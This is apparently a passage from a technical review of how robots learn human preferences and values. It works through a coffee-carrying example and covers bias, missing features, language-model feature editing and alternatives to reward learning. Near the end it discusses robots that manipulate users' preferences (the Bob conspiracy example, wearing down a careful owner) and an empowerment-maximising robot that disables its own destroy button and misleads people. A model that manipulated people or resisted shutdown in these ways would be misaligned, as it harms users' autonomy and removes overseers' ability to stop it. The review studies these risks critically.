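The robot can also be wrong about the choice set. Suppose a stiff shoulder keeps the owner from reaching far enough for the long path. They can take the short path or a middle one, which has length 1.5 and endangers the laptop half as much as the short path. The middle path scores −3 for a careful owner and −1.5 for an indifferent one. The owner takes the middle path, and β = 1.

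| Options the robot assumes | Belief in "careful" after one trip | After five |
|---|---|---|
| Short and middle (correct) | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Short, middle and long | 0.44 | 0.24 |

The owner has kept the cup as far from the laptop as they can, but the second robot takes this as evidence that they don't care. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan studied such errors in 2020. Some were harmless, but others can be catastrophic, as Skalse and Abate put it.

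Ananth Jonnavittula and Dylan Losey argued in 2021 that a robot should err towards underestimating a person's options, because many people who need an assistive robot can't physically demonstrate what they want. Their robot compares a demonstration only with similar or simpler ones. At the extreme, a robot that assumes the owner had no alternative learns nothing from the trip, which is better than learning the opposite of the truth. This caution leads to errors when the person is more capable than the robot assumes. If the owner could have taken the long path and chose the middle one anyway, 0.44 is the right belief and 0.66 is too high.

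Near-duplicate options distort the robot's belief even when all of them are available. In 2020, Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed giving each option less weight the more options there are with similar features. In the earlier example with ten nearly identical short paths, sharing the weight of one path among them brings the belief in "careful" back down from 0.92 to 0.77. This correction depends on the features the robot uses, so it may treat two paths as identical when they differ in a way that matters to the owner.

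### Estimating how reliable people are

An engineer who can't say what mistakes people make can still measure how often they make them, by watching someone perform a task whose reward is already known. Suppose the owner agrees to carry an empty cup as quickly as possible, so that only length matters and the short path is better by 1 point. If the owner takes the short path with probability p, then β = ln(p/(1 − p)), the same conversion as for the accuracy of feedback labels in policy shaping. An owner who takes it 73% of the time has a β of about 1. If habit sends them the long way nearly half the time, so that p is 0.525, then β is 0.1. The robot still doesn't know about the habit, but it now treats this owner's choice of path as weak evidence of what they value. Five long trips with a full cup would raise its belief in "careful" to only 0.68, instead of 0.997.

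Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues examined this approach in 2022, using a separate β for each type of feedback. They found that overestimating people's reliability was especially harmful, and that fitting β to data helped even when people's mistakes were systematic. A single number for each type is still crude, because the same person may be reliable about one question and biased about another.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* therefore calculates β separately for each answer. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice. Then

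$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

Here, θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one-half, not the reward weights, and k sets how sharply β falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, an answer with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. The judge considers both the question and the person's answer, so someone who avoids a well-known trap still counts as reliable.

The researchers tested this on language models, using questions designed to trigger biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. They labelled the biased answer as the preferred one three times out of four. On the larger of two question sets, a model chose the unbiased answer 42% of the time before training. After training with a fixed β, that share fell below 2%, because the model had learned to agree with the majority of the labels. With a separate β for each answer, it rose to 68%. At the settings above, three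 biased labels would carry a combined weight of roughly 0.14 against 0.95 for the unbiased one, so a good judge can outweigh the majority.

The improvement depends on how well the judge recognises each type of bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four types where it did little better than guessing. The researchers also corrected the judge, using 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types it scored backwards and then reversing those scores.

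These questions also had correct answers, which a coffee owner's preference does not, and the researchers generated the biased labels themselves rather than collecting them from people. The judge's idea of a biased choice is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and the researchers acknowledge that letting a language model decide which of a person's choices to discount risks paternalism. If an owner enjoys the longer walk but the judge mistakes this for a habit, the robot will learn to ignore that preference.

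## When the robot lacks the concepts a person cares about, 2018–2026

Even a robot with an accurate model of how its owner makes choices will learn the wrong thing if none of its features describes what the owner cares about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot has a feature for its height above the table but none for its distance from people. Her push happens to lower the arm a little, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

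A robot that keeps a full belief instead of a single estimate has the same problem, because its probabilities must add up to 1 over the goals it can represent. If all of those goals are wrong, the one that best fits the person's behavior still gains probability. Suppose the coffee robot measures only the length of a path, and its owner takes the long path to protect the laptop. With β = 1, one trip raises the robot's belief that the owner likes long paths from 0.5 to 0.73, and five trips raise it to 0.99. The robot will then take detours even in rooms with no laptop.

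### Noticing that no goal fits

Bobu and her co-authors estimate β together with θ. If no goal the robot knows explains what the person did unless β is low, the robot probably lacks a feature.

Take the earlier example with paths of lengths 1, 2 and 3 and a robot that measures only length. It considers owners who prefer short paths (a weight of −1) and owners who prefer long ones (+1), each with a β of either 5 or 0.1. All four combinations start out equally likely. After one trip, the robot's beliefs are:

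| Length of the path taken | Belief that β is low | Belief that the owner prefers short paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The middle path is a poor choice whether the owner prefers short paths or long ones, so the robot infers that the goals it knows almost certainly don't explain the choice, and it learns nothing about length. But if the owner takes the longest path to keep the coffee well away from the laptop, the robot wrongly infers that the owner likes long paths. The check only detects behaviour that no known goal explains, so it misses cases like this, where a wrong goal explains the behaviour well.

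Both things happened with real people in a later study, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020). Twelve people guided a JACO arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot's belief stayed spread across all its goals, at the lowest values of β. But from another starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the goal was to avoid the laptop.

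The robot also made the opposite mistake, failing at first to recognise a goal it already knew. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole trip, so the best movement by that measure was to go straight down and stay there. The robot treated people's more natural movements as noise and needed several demonstrations to recognise the goal.

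An arm that someone is pushing has no time for the full calculation. For pushes, the 2018 method therefore estimates β from how efficient the push was:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

Here u is the push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions of the push, one per joint. Someone who wants the arm lower will push it down, so u and u* are almost the same and β̂ is high. If someone pushes it sideways and it dips slightly, a much gentler downward push would have lowered it as much, so β̂ is low. For an arm with seven joints and a push with ‖u‖² = 4, β̂ is 7 if ‖u*‖² is 3.5 and only 1 if ‖u*‖² is 0.5.

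The robot converts β̂ into a probability p that the push was about a feature in its model. To calibrate this step, the researchers told 12 people what to correct and recorded their pushes. The robot then roughly scales the usual correction update by p, so a push that probably concerns something else hardly changes the weights.

In a study with 12 people, a robot arm carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle, and in half the tasks it lacked the feature people were trying to correct. In those tasks, the cautious robot ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than a robot that learned from every push. When the robot had the right feature, the two did equally well. Participants noticed less unintended learning from the cautious robot, but they didn't rate it significantly higher for understanding them or for doing the task their way. This makes sense, because a robot that discounts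 a push avoids learning a wrong goal but still doesn't know the right one.

A larger set of features doesn't remove the need for this check. Bobu and colleagues point out that it can even make misunderstandings harder to detect, because a robot that can represent more goals is more likely to find a wrong one that fits the person's input.

### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that notices it is missing a feature can ask the person to teach it that feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a low β̂ prompts the robot to ask for *feature traces*. The person gives a trace by moving the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away. A neural network then learns to give each state a value φ between 0 and 1. It learns from the traces using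 the same formula as for comparisons, with φ in place of the reward. A higher φ means that the state has more of the feature, not that the person likes it better.

Each state in a trace should have a higher value than all the later ones, so a single trace of 11 states gives 55 comparisons. The network also learns that all traces start at about the same value and end at about the same value. Including these start and end pairs, ten traces give 640 training pairs. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then updates that weight using the push it couldn't explain.

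In tests on a JACO arm and in a user study in simulation, learning from traces took much less human input than learning a reward from full demonstrations with a neural network, and the reward it produced worked better in unfamiliar situations. People can also use traces to teach things that are hard to put into words. One tested feature was personal space, which extends farther in front of a person than to the side. But the network picked up accidental correlations when it trained on positions and orientations together, so the researchers used only one or the other.

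*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that people can teach each feature separately before demonstrating the whole task. Participants taught good features and found the process intuitive, but they had to know which feature they were teaching. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fair assumption after a correction, since the person has just pushed the arm for a reason.

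In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu (2023) argues that a robot's *representation*, the set of features it uses to describe a task, should match the person's own sense of what matters. Missing features are one way it can fail to match. A large collection of recorded behaviour can't guarantee a match, because it won't cover every person, home and task. People also disagree about what counts as "close", so a feature with the right name can still be wrong for a particular owner. The thesis therefore proposes that people help build the representation instead of only supplying data.

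### Features that people neglect

A robot may have the right feature and still not learn that it matters. The careful owner, for example, kept the cup upright but forgot about the laptop. Giving the laptop feature a weight of zero explains such demonstrations well, so the robot's overall β stays high and the check for missing features detects no problem.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (May 2026), Merker and colleagues look for such neglected features with the model in which each feature has its own β:

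$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\xi)\Big)$$

Demonstrations show only the product of β_i and θ_i, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish inattention (β_i = 0) from indifference (θ_i = 0).

The robot can still work out which features to ask about, because people keep a feature steady when they are controlling it. If the cup passes the laptop at 30, 31, 29, 30 and 30 centimetres on five trips, the variance is 0.5. If it passes at 10, 45, 25, 60 and 30 centimetres, the variance is about 368, and the owner probably wasn't controlling the distance. What counts as a high variance depends on the feature and the scene, so the researchers simulated a demonstrator for each possible subset of features a person might care about. They recorded how much each feature varied when the demonstrator cared about it and when they didn't. The robot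 then uses Bayes' rule to find the set of neglected features that best fits a real person's demonstrations.

Low variance doesn't prove that someone was paying attention. If the laptop is always in a far corner, the cup may pass it at about the same distance every time without anyone trying.

The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. For that feature, it assumes a low β in the original demonstrations and a high β in the new ones. For the other features, it assumes a high β in the original demonstrations and a low β in the new ones. It assumes the same weights θ for both sets. If the distance to the laptop still varies widely when the owner is focusing on it, the robot can conclude that the owner doesn't care about that distance.

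In simulation, a JACO arm learned the coffee task from 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of the task's four features, followed by up to five targeted demonstrations. With one neglected feature, the method beat asking about random features in all four cases. The gain was smallest for height above the table, because movements that did well on the other three features tended to do well on height too.

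Twelve people then taught a real Franka arm under three conditions. The robot either asked for demonstrations without explanation, first performed the movement it thought best, or named the feature it was unsure about. The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst available movements:

| What the robot did before asking | Average change |
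|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Performed its best movement | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

Only naming the feature helped, but the gain was small and came mostly from how the robot processed the demonstrations. Without the separate β values, the same demonstrations changed the result by −0.017. When all three conditions used those values, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. A robot can justify using separate β values only if it knows what the person was attending to, so naming the feature may be useful mainly for helping the robot interpret the person's answer.

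Merker and colleagues acknowledge that their request was ambiguous. When the robot said it was uncertain about "distance to the laptop", some people demonstrated a safe working distance and others moved the arm as far away as they could. The study also didn't test whether the robot can tell when someone doesn't care about a feature, because the researchers told everyone to care about all four. An owner who doesn't care how close the arm gets to the laptop might take the request as a sign that they should.

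### Asking for comparisons instead

Someone who struggled to demonstrate a feature once may struggle again. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), Merker and colleagues therefore have the robot ask for comparisons after it has diagnosed the problem. The usual method would start from the belief that the demonstrations produced. If the owner had forgotten the laptop, that belief would wrongly put the laptop's weight near zero, and the robot would waste its first questions correcting it. The new method starts from an edited belief, a normal distribution over the weights:

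| Type of feature | Starting estimate of the weight | Confidence in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | From the demonstrations | From the demonstrations |
| Neglected | 0 | None, so all values are equally likely |
| Irrelevant | 0 | High |

A language model votes ten times on whether each feature is irrelevant. If eight votes mark the bowl as irrelevant, the robot's confidence that the bowl's feature weight is zero is 80% of what it would be after a unanimous vote. The robot chooses questions by information gain, so it then asks about the neglected features, which account for most of its uncertainty.

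The researchers simulated 20 cases, using two scenes with different combinations of one or two neglected features. The edited belief improved the robot's reward over the usual method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene where the robot carried a utensil near a stove and a person. The neglected features in that case were the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Since this is the best result from many comparisons, the averages are a better guide to what to expect. If the robot wrongly decides that a well-taught feature was neglected, it discards a good estimate and starts out worse.

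The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on when comparing two movements. In simulations with one neglected feature, this helped at first, but performance then declined. An owner who thinks only about the laptop can teach the robot to avoid it, but can't teach it how long a detour is worth taking to do so.

Twelve people answered ten questions per task in a simulated version of the coffee scene. Editing the belief and naming the feature each significantly improved the learned reward by about the same amount. Doing both worked better than either alone. Naming the feature also made the questions easier and reduced the average workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But people didn't significantly prefer it, and one participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others.

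These results show that targeted questions work when the robot knows which features the demonstrations neglected. The researchers gave it the correct list, and a program supplied the flawed demonstrations. The study therefore didn't test whether a robot can identify the features a real person has neglected and then learn that same person's preferences about them.

### Editing features in ordinary language

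Feature traces can teach the robot about a laptop, but "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" is quicker to say and also gives a reason. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (October 2026) uses a language model to turn such corrections into changes to the robot's features. The system, FLEX, applies three operations in order:

1. *Add*: the model checks whether the existing features cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new feature, such as distance to the laptop, and writes code to measure it.
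2. *Generalise*: the model infers the purpose of the correction and broadens features to match, for example from the laptop to all electronics.
3. *Mask*: the model goes through the features one at a time and removes those that don't matter, such as distance to a bowl.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. The researchers compared FLEX with a method that only adds features, one that lists every feature it can think of and removes some, and one that asks the language model to rewrite the whole list at once. All four used GPT-4o. In a small simulated world with corrections like "Don't burn yourself on the stove", these were the average scores, where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst:

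| Operations the case required | FLEX | Only adds | Only removes | Rewrites the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The researchers designed each case to require particular operations, so the results don't measure how often people's corrections require all three. In separate tests, the model made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when generalising and 3.8% when masking. If these errors were independent, about one in six corrections requiring all three operations would contain at least one error. An unnecessary feature may do little harm, though, if the weight learned for it from the demonstrations is near zero.

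In sequences of five corrections on a simulated Franka arm, FLEX usually learned the right reward after one or two and kept it, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. Twelve people then typed their own corrections. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both the adding and the removing method for understanding their intent, but not for ease of use. The researchers had chosen the preferences that people were to teach the robot, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and a language model is likely to guess preferences of this kind.

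FLEX changes only which features the robot considers. If an owner says "Stay even further away from the laptop", the system ignores "even further", because those words concern how much weight a feature gets.

### Common sense and unusual owners

The language model saves people a lot of work in these systems. Four candidate features give 16 possible sets of neglected features, and eight give 256, so removing the apple and the fork from the candidates makes the diagnosis much easier and spares the owner pointless questions. Generalising also lets the robot apply one remark about a laptop to a phone that arrives the following week. Demonstrations with only the laptop could not ensure that the phone is protected, however many the person gave.

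But the filter in both of Merker and colleagues' studies prompts GPT-5.2 to judge what "a typical human" would consider necessary, and to leave a feature out if the answer is unclear. Suppose the bowl on the table is an heirloom, and its owner hates to see anything pass over it. The May method removes the bowl before looking for neglected features, so the robot never asks about it. The October method keeps the bowl but gives a fairly high initial probability to its weight being zero, so the robot has little reason to ask about it. If the robot also tells the owner to focus on the laptop, it assumes that the answers have nothing to do with the bowl, so no answer can change its estimate of the bowl's weight. The cautious user in the first section had the same problem when the robot discarded the laptop because nobody had mentioned electronics.

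FLEX at least lets the owner tell the robot to avoid the bowl, but they would have to notice the problem first. The paper also acknowledges that the language model's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

Broad features can also weaken a preference that the robot has already learned. The example code in FLEX's prompts averages a feature over all the objects it covers. Suppose the careful owner's penalty of 3 for passing the laptop now applies to electronics in general, and three other devices are out of the way. Averaging over the four devices cuts the penalty for passing the laptop to 0.75. This is less than the 1-point penalty for the detour, so the robot carries the coffee past the laptop until new demonstrations raise the weight.

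Merker and colleagues suggest that, before requesting any demonstrations, a robot could name the features it is unsure about and ask whether they matter. This would help the heirloom's owner only if the robot asked before the language model removed the bowl from the list.

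## Alternatives to inferring a reward function, 2017–2026

A robot that asks about the heirloom bowl learns better features and weights, but it still learns one fixed reward function for one owner. Some researchers doubt that such a function is the right thing to learn. One objection is that a reward function can't express much of what people value. Another is that people's values change, sometimes because of the robot.

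### Norms and reasons

People usually judge an action by the person's intentions and reasons, the norms that applied, and what the person would have done in other circumstances, as well as by its result. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that inverse reinforcement learning misses most of this because it only infers preferences from behaviour. A robot that has watched people queue may stand in line correctly but be unable to explain that it is waiting for a ticket, or that this is how queues work. When it makes a mistake, nobody can look up the faulty rule and change it.

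Such a robot also learns whatever its demonstrators do. In one example from Arnold and colleagues, a trinket costs $30 and is worth $60 to a customer, and a shoplifter who gets caught loses 100 points. Counting each dollar as a point, buying the trinket earns 30 points. Stealing it earns, on average, 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught, which is more than buying earns whenever that chance is below 30%. A robot that learns from customers who reason this way will learn to steal. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for any method that learns morality by observation.

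Their other argument is specific to reward functions and concerns norms that depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a robot carries dishes through a hall between a kitchen and a dining room, and must always go on to the room it didn't just come from. If the robot's state records only where it is now, every reward function over states and actions has an optimal policy that always turns the same way in the hall. A robot with that policy might keep going back to the dining room without returning to the kitchen. The right behaviour is also optimal under some reward functions, but it is never the only optimal behaviour.

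An engineer could add "came from the kitchen" to the state, which might make the example seem contrived. Arnold and colleagues answer that to cover every conceivable norm, the state would have to contain the robot's whole history. No state would then recur, so the robot couldn't generalise from one to another. The engineer could store only the relevant parts of the history, but something other than inverse reinforcement learning would have to determine which parts those are.

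This point is fair, but it is largely an instance of the missing-feature problem. It also doesn't apply to methods that score whole trajectories, since "number of wrong turns" is a valid feature of a trajectory. The drawback of these methods, as Tan and colleagues point out, is that even more reward functions fit the same behaviour.

Arnold and colleagues propose writing norms in formal logic and letting the robot maximise reward only among the actions that best satisfy them. The robot could learn new norms from instructions in ordinary language or infer them from examples. Explicit norms are easier to inspect and correct than weights, but they can be too rigid for questions of degree. For example, a strict norm against endangering a laptop would justify a detour of any length.

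Tan and colleagues want the robot to model how people arrive at their preferences. In their account, a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as possible, and then decides. The weighing can leave some options unranked. A robot with this model might work out that the coffee owner protects the laptop because it belongs to a colleague, and so take similar care with a borrowed book.

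"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024) treats reward learning as suitable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. Carrying coffee is probably another such task. For a general-purpose assistant, the paper instead proposes the standard of a good assistant. Such an assistant stays unsure about what the person wants, leaves hard choices to them, and may refuse a request to harm somebody else.

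The proposal is only a partial replacement, because Tan and colleagues accept that the assistant must still learn each user's preferences. The proposal limits what the assistant may do with that knowledge. They offer no experiment and leave it to society to decide what good assistance is.

### Robots that change what people want

A robot that earns more reward under some instructions than others has an incentive to talk its user into the easier ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this kind of incentive. They extend the Markov decision process so that the person's reward parameters θ can change, and so that the robot's actions can change them:

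$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

In the paper's main example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates seeing more of them at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings, each counted as he gives it, loses 100 on the first step, breaks even on the second and is ahead from the third. It will therefore convert him, even though he did not want this beforehand.

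The same thing could happen with the coffee. A careful owner scores the short path at −4 and the long path at −2, while an indifferent owner scores the short path at −1. Suppose two trips past the laptop make a careful owner indifferent. After n trips along the short path, the robot's total is −8 − (n − 2), compared with −2n for the long path. From the seventh trip on, the robot's total is higher if it wears the owner down than if it respects their wishes.

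The robot could instead keep the reward function it learned at the start. But then it would continue taking detours after the owner had bought a waterproof case for the laptop and really had stopped minding. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Periodically relearning the reward doesn't necessarily help, because someone the system has already changed may ask to stay that way.

An assistant that keeps optimizing a person's initial reward can still have an incentive to influence them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step is then worth −10 by his new standards.

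Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each:

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The person at the start | Locks in early views |
| The person as they would have developed without the robot | Gives up on helping people develop further |
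| The person at each moment, if the robot leaves their development unchanged | May permit almost nothing |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Still allows tricks such as clickbait |
| One version of the person that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version the person could become | May permit only inaction |

The last objective allows a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as an inactive robot. This prevents the worst manipulation, but Bob's two selves disagree completely, so the robot must stay inactive.

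The numbers don't show that Bob's original view should take priority. If the system had introduced him to opera instead, the same numbers might describe a good teacher. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right objective sometimes can't be derived from the mathematics, and that someone has to make a moral judgement about which influences are legitimate. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it.

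The examples are deliberately simple, and they show what an ideal optimiser would do, not how often real robots manipulate people. A coffee robot that never practises on its owner and plans only one trip at a time has little opportunity to discover that it can wear its owner down. But planning over a shorter period doesn't remove every incentive to manipulate people, because some tactics, such as clickbait, work immediately and lose trust only later.

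### Coadaptive alignment

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, accept that robots influence people and propose that they do so on purpose. Their robot keeps a belief about the person's internal state p, which includes trust, comfort and expectations, as well as tracking the state of the task e. It pursues two rewards at once:

$$R(e, p, a) = \langle r_{\text{task}}(e, a),\; r_{\text{sat}}(e, p, a) \rangle$$

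The first reward is for progress on the task, and the second is for the person's satisfaction. For example, the robot might slow down after a clumsy movement to win back its owner's trust.

So far the evidence supports only one premise of this proposal, that a robot's movements affect how competent it seems. Students were told to drive a Spot, a four-legged robot, towards a goal either competently or incompetently. Competence ratings from observers who didn't know the instruction correlated with it at 0.69, and the drivers' own ratings correlated with it at 0.78. This result is unsurprising, and the study didn't test robots that choose their actions to change people's minds.

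Carroll and colleagues' first objective illustrates the risk. A robot rewarded for its owner's current satisfaction is also rewarded for making the owner easier to satisfy, for instance by keeping expectations low. Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge that a robot able to influence people for the better can use the same means to manipulate them. They argue that robots affect people whether or not anyone models the effect, and that engineers can limit only effects they have modelled. They suggest capping how fast a robot may change someone's trust, but leave such safeguards to future work. Their proposal therefore gives the robot an incentive to influence people without yet limiting how far it can go.

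*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that if interaction helps create preferences, satisfying them can't show whether a system respected someone's agency or shaped what they came to want. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a review of 172 papers, similarly defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines. This definition fits life with a household robot better than a single round of training does, but it doesn't specify which changes the robot should avoid causing.

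### Helping without knowing the goal

A robot may be able to help someone without learning what they want, by keeping as many goals as possible within their reach. This is the idea behind *empowerment*, a measure that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. Empowerment is the most information that a person's actions can carry about what happens next. Someone who can reliably bring about any of k different outcomes has log₂ k bits of empowerment.

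*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) turns this into a reward for the robot:

$$r = \big(\phi(s, a^R, a^H) - \phi'(s, a^R)\big)^{\top} \psi(g)$$

Here φ, φ′ and ψ are lists of numbers that neural networks learn, not the hand-written features of earlier sections, and g is a state that occurs later. The first product estimates how strongly the robot's action and the person's action together predict g. The second does the same without the person's action. Their difference is roughly

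$$\log \frac{P(g \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(g \mid s, a^R)}$$

which is large when the person's action made a difference to what followed.

Suppose a robot's owner is in a hallway and is equally likely to turn left for the kitchen or right for the study. If both doors are open, knowing which way she turned raises the probability of the room she reaches from 1/2 to 1, so the reward is 1 bit. If the study is locked and she ends up in the kitchen either way, the reward is 0. The robot can therefore increase its reward by unlocking the study, even though it doesn't know which room she wants.

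The algorithm alternates between collecting experience, updating these estimates and training the robot to earn more of the reward. It outperformed earlier empowerment methods in synthetic tests and also worked in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook together. Programs played the human, so these results provide little evidence about whether people would feel helped.

The coffee task shows both the appeal and the limits of this approach. A soaked laptop would keep its owner from achieving many goals, so an empowering robot would take a detour to avoid spilling on it, even without seeing any demonstrations. But it would take the same detour for an owner who doesn't care. It would also have no reason to set plates down gently if they survive being dropped, because the owner can do the same things afterwards.

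### A fair version, and the problem of too many options

More options aren't always better. Someone choosing from a menu of 100 dishes may pick the wrong one, and a robot that maximises the number of possible outcomes takes no account of this. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore measure a person's power by how reliably they can reach their possible goals:

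$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,2}$$

C_g is the chance that the person would reach goal g if they wanted to, discounted for delay. Squaring it gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably. Someone who can certainly reach either of two goals has 1 bit of power, while someone with a 50% chance of reaching each of four has 0.

This gives a menu a best size. Suppose the person is noisily rational with β = 2, and each option leads to a different goal. Ignoring the discount, the sum inside the logarithm is:

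| Options offered | Chance of picking the intended one | Effective number of goals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.5 |

Offering about six options is best, and offering 20 is no more useful than offering two. In general, the best number is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably the person chooses, so a more reliable person should get more options.

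To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where I_h is the power of person h and ξ sets how strongly the robot avoids inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined power of 1, while people with 3 bits and 1 bit have only 0.68. At this setting, no gain for one person can make up for another, equally powerful person's losing their last bit.

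Heitzig and Potham derive several kinds of behaviour from this objective. In one example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the robot should ask for confirmation once. The robot will usually let people pause it, because they lose its help only temporarily, but it will usually disable a button that would destroy it, because that loss would be permanent. It might also mislead people about each other's intentions if the false beliefs helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that such effects are undesirable, because the robot produces them only when they increase people's power as the formula measures it. But people may want a destroy button in case the formula is wrong, and this argument doesn't address that case.

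Their menu result addresses the objection that people make mistakes, but people also have other reasons for wanting fewer options. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An empowering robot would treat her wish to remove the temptation as just one of the many goals she might have.

The robot also still needs a model of how people act when they have a given goal, so it can still misjudge them. Heitzig and Potham's paper is purely theoretical, and they leave the experiments to a companion paper. They suggest a compromise in which the robot gives more weight to goals the person probably has, though at its extreme this becomes an assistance game again.

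### Robot constitutions

Developers can also write down what a robot should and shouldn't do. In 2025, Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed *robot constitutions*, lists of rules in ordinary language that a vision-language model uses to judge a proposed action. A language model can apply such rules to situations that a rule in formal logic would not cover, though it may misread the rules.

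The researchers generated many of the rules automatically from real-world material, then used an automatic amendment process to make them more nuanced. To test the results, they built the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of undesirable situations based on images of real scenes and hospital injury reports. With the best generated constitution, the model's judgements agreed with people's 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or with ones people had written. Later that year, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-2.0, which added videos of safe scenes becoming dangerous and limits specific to a robot's body.

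A constitution suits hazards that nearly everyone wants to avoid. A rule against carrying liquids over electronics would protect the laptop from the first day, whereas a robot that learns from pushes has to make the mistake first. But hospital reports contain nothing about an heirloom bowl. Its owner could add a rule, but only after thinking of it. The benchmark mainly tests whether a model recognises a bad situation, which doesn't guarantee that the robot will handle it well.

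### Groups with different values

Rules that apply to everyone, such as a reward function learned from pooled answers, can hide disagreement. Suppose a delivery robot serves a building where a quarter of the residents are careful about laptops and the rest are indifferent. Averaging their weights gives a laptop penalty of 0.75, which is less than the 1-point penalty for the detour, so the robot takes the short path even for the careful residents.

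Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn separate weights for groups of people with similar values. They assume that everyone roughly agrees on what each value means but not on how much it matters. The reward for person j is then

$$R_j(s, a) = w_{k(j)} \cdot \mathbf{R}(s, a)$$

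The vector **R** scores an action on each value, such as safety or comfort, and is the same for everyone. The weights w are those of the group k(j) that the algorithm has assigned the person to.

Each person says which of two trajectories better serves a particular value and which they prefer overall. The algorithm fits both kinds of answer with the Bradley–Terry model. It then alternates between assigning people to the group that best fits their answers and improving the groups' weights. Meanwhile, it trains a policy for each group and collects answers about the resulting behaviour, so that the learned rewards also hold beyond the original examples.

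The tests used two simulated tasks. In one, firefighters balanced professional practice against saving lives at any cost. In the other, a car balanced reaching its destination against pedestrians' safety and passengers' comfort. These are the average shares of new comparisons that each method's groups predicted correctly:

| Method | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping from a fixed set of answers | 91.5% | 77.1% |
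| Existing method, with groups added afterwards | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| New method | 96.8% | 90.8% |

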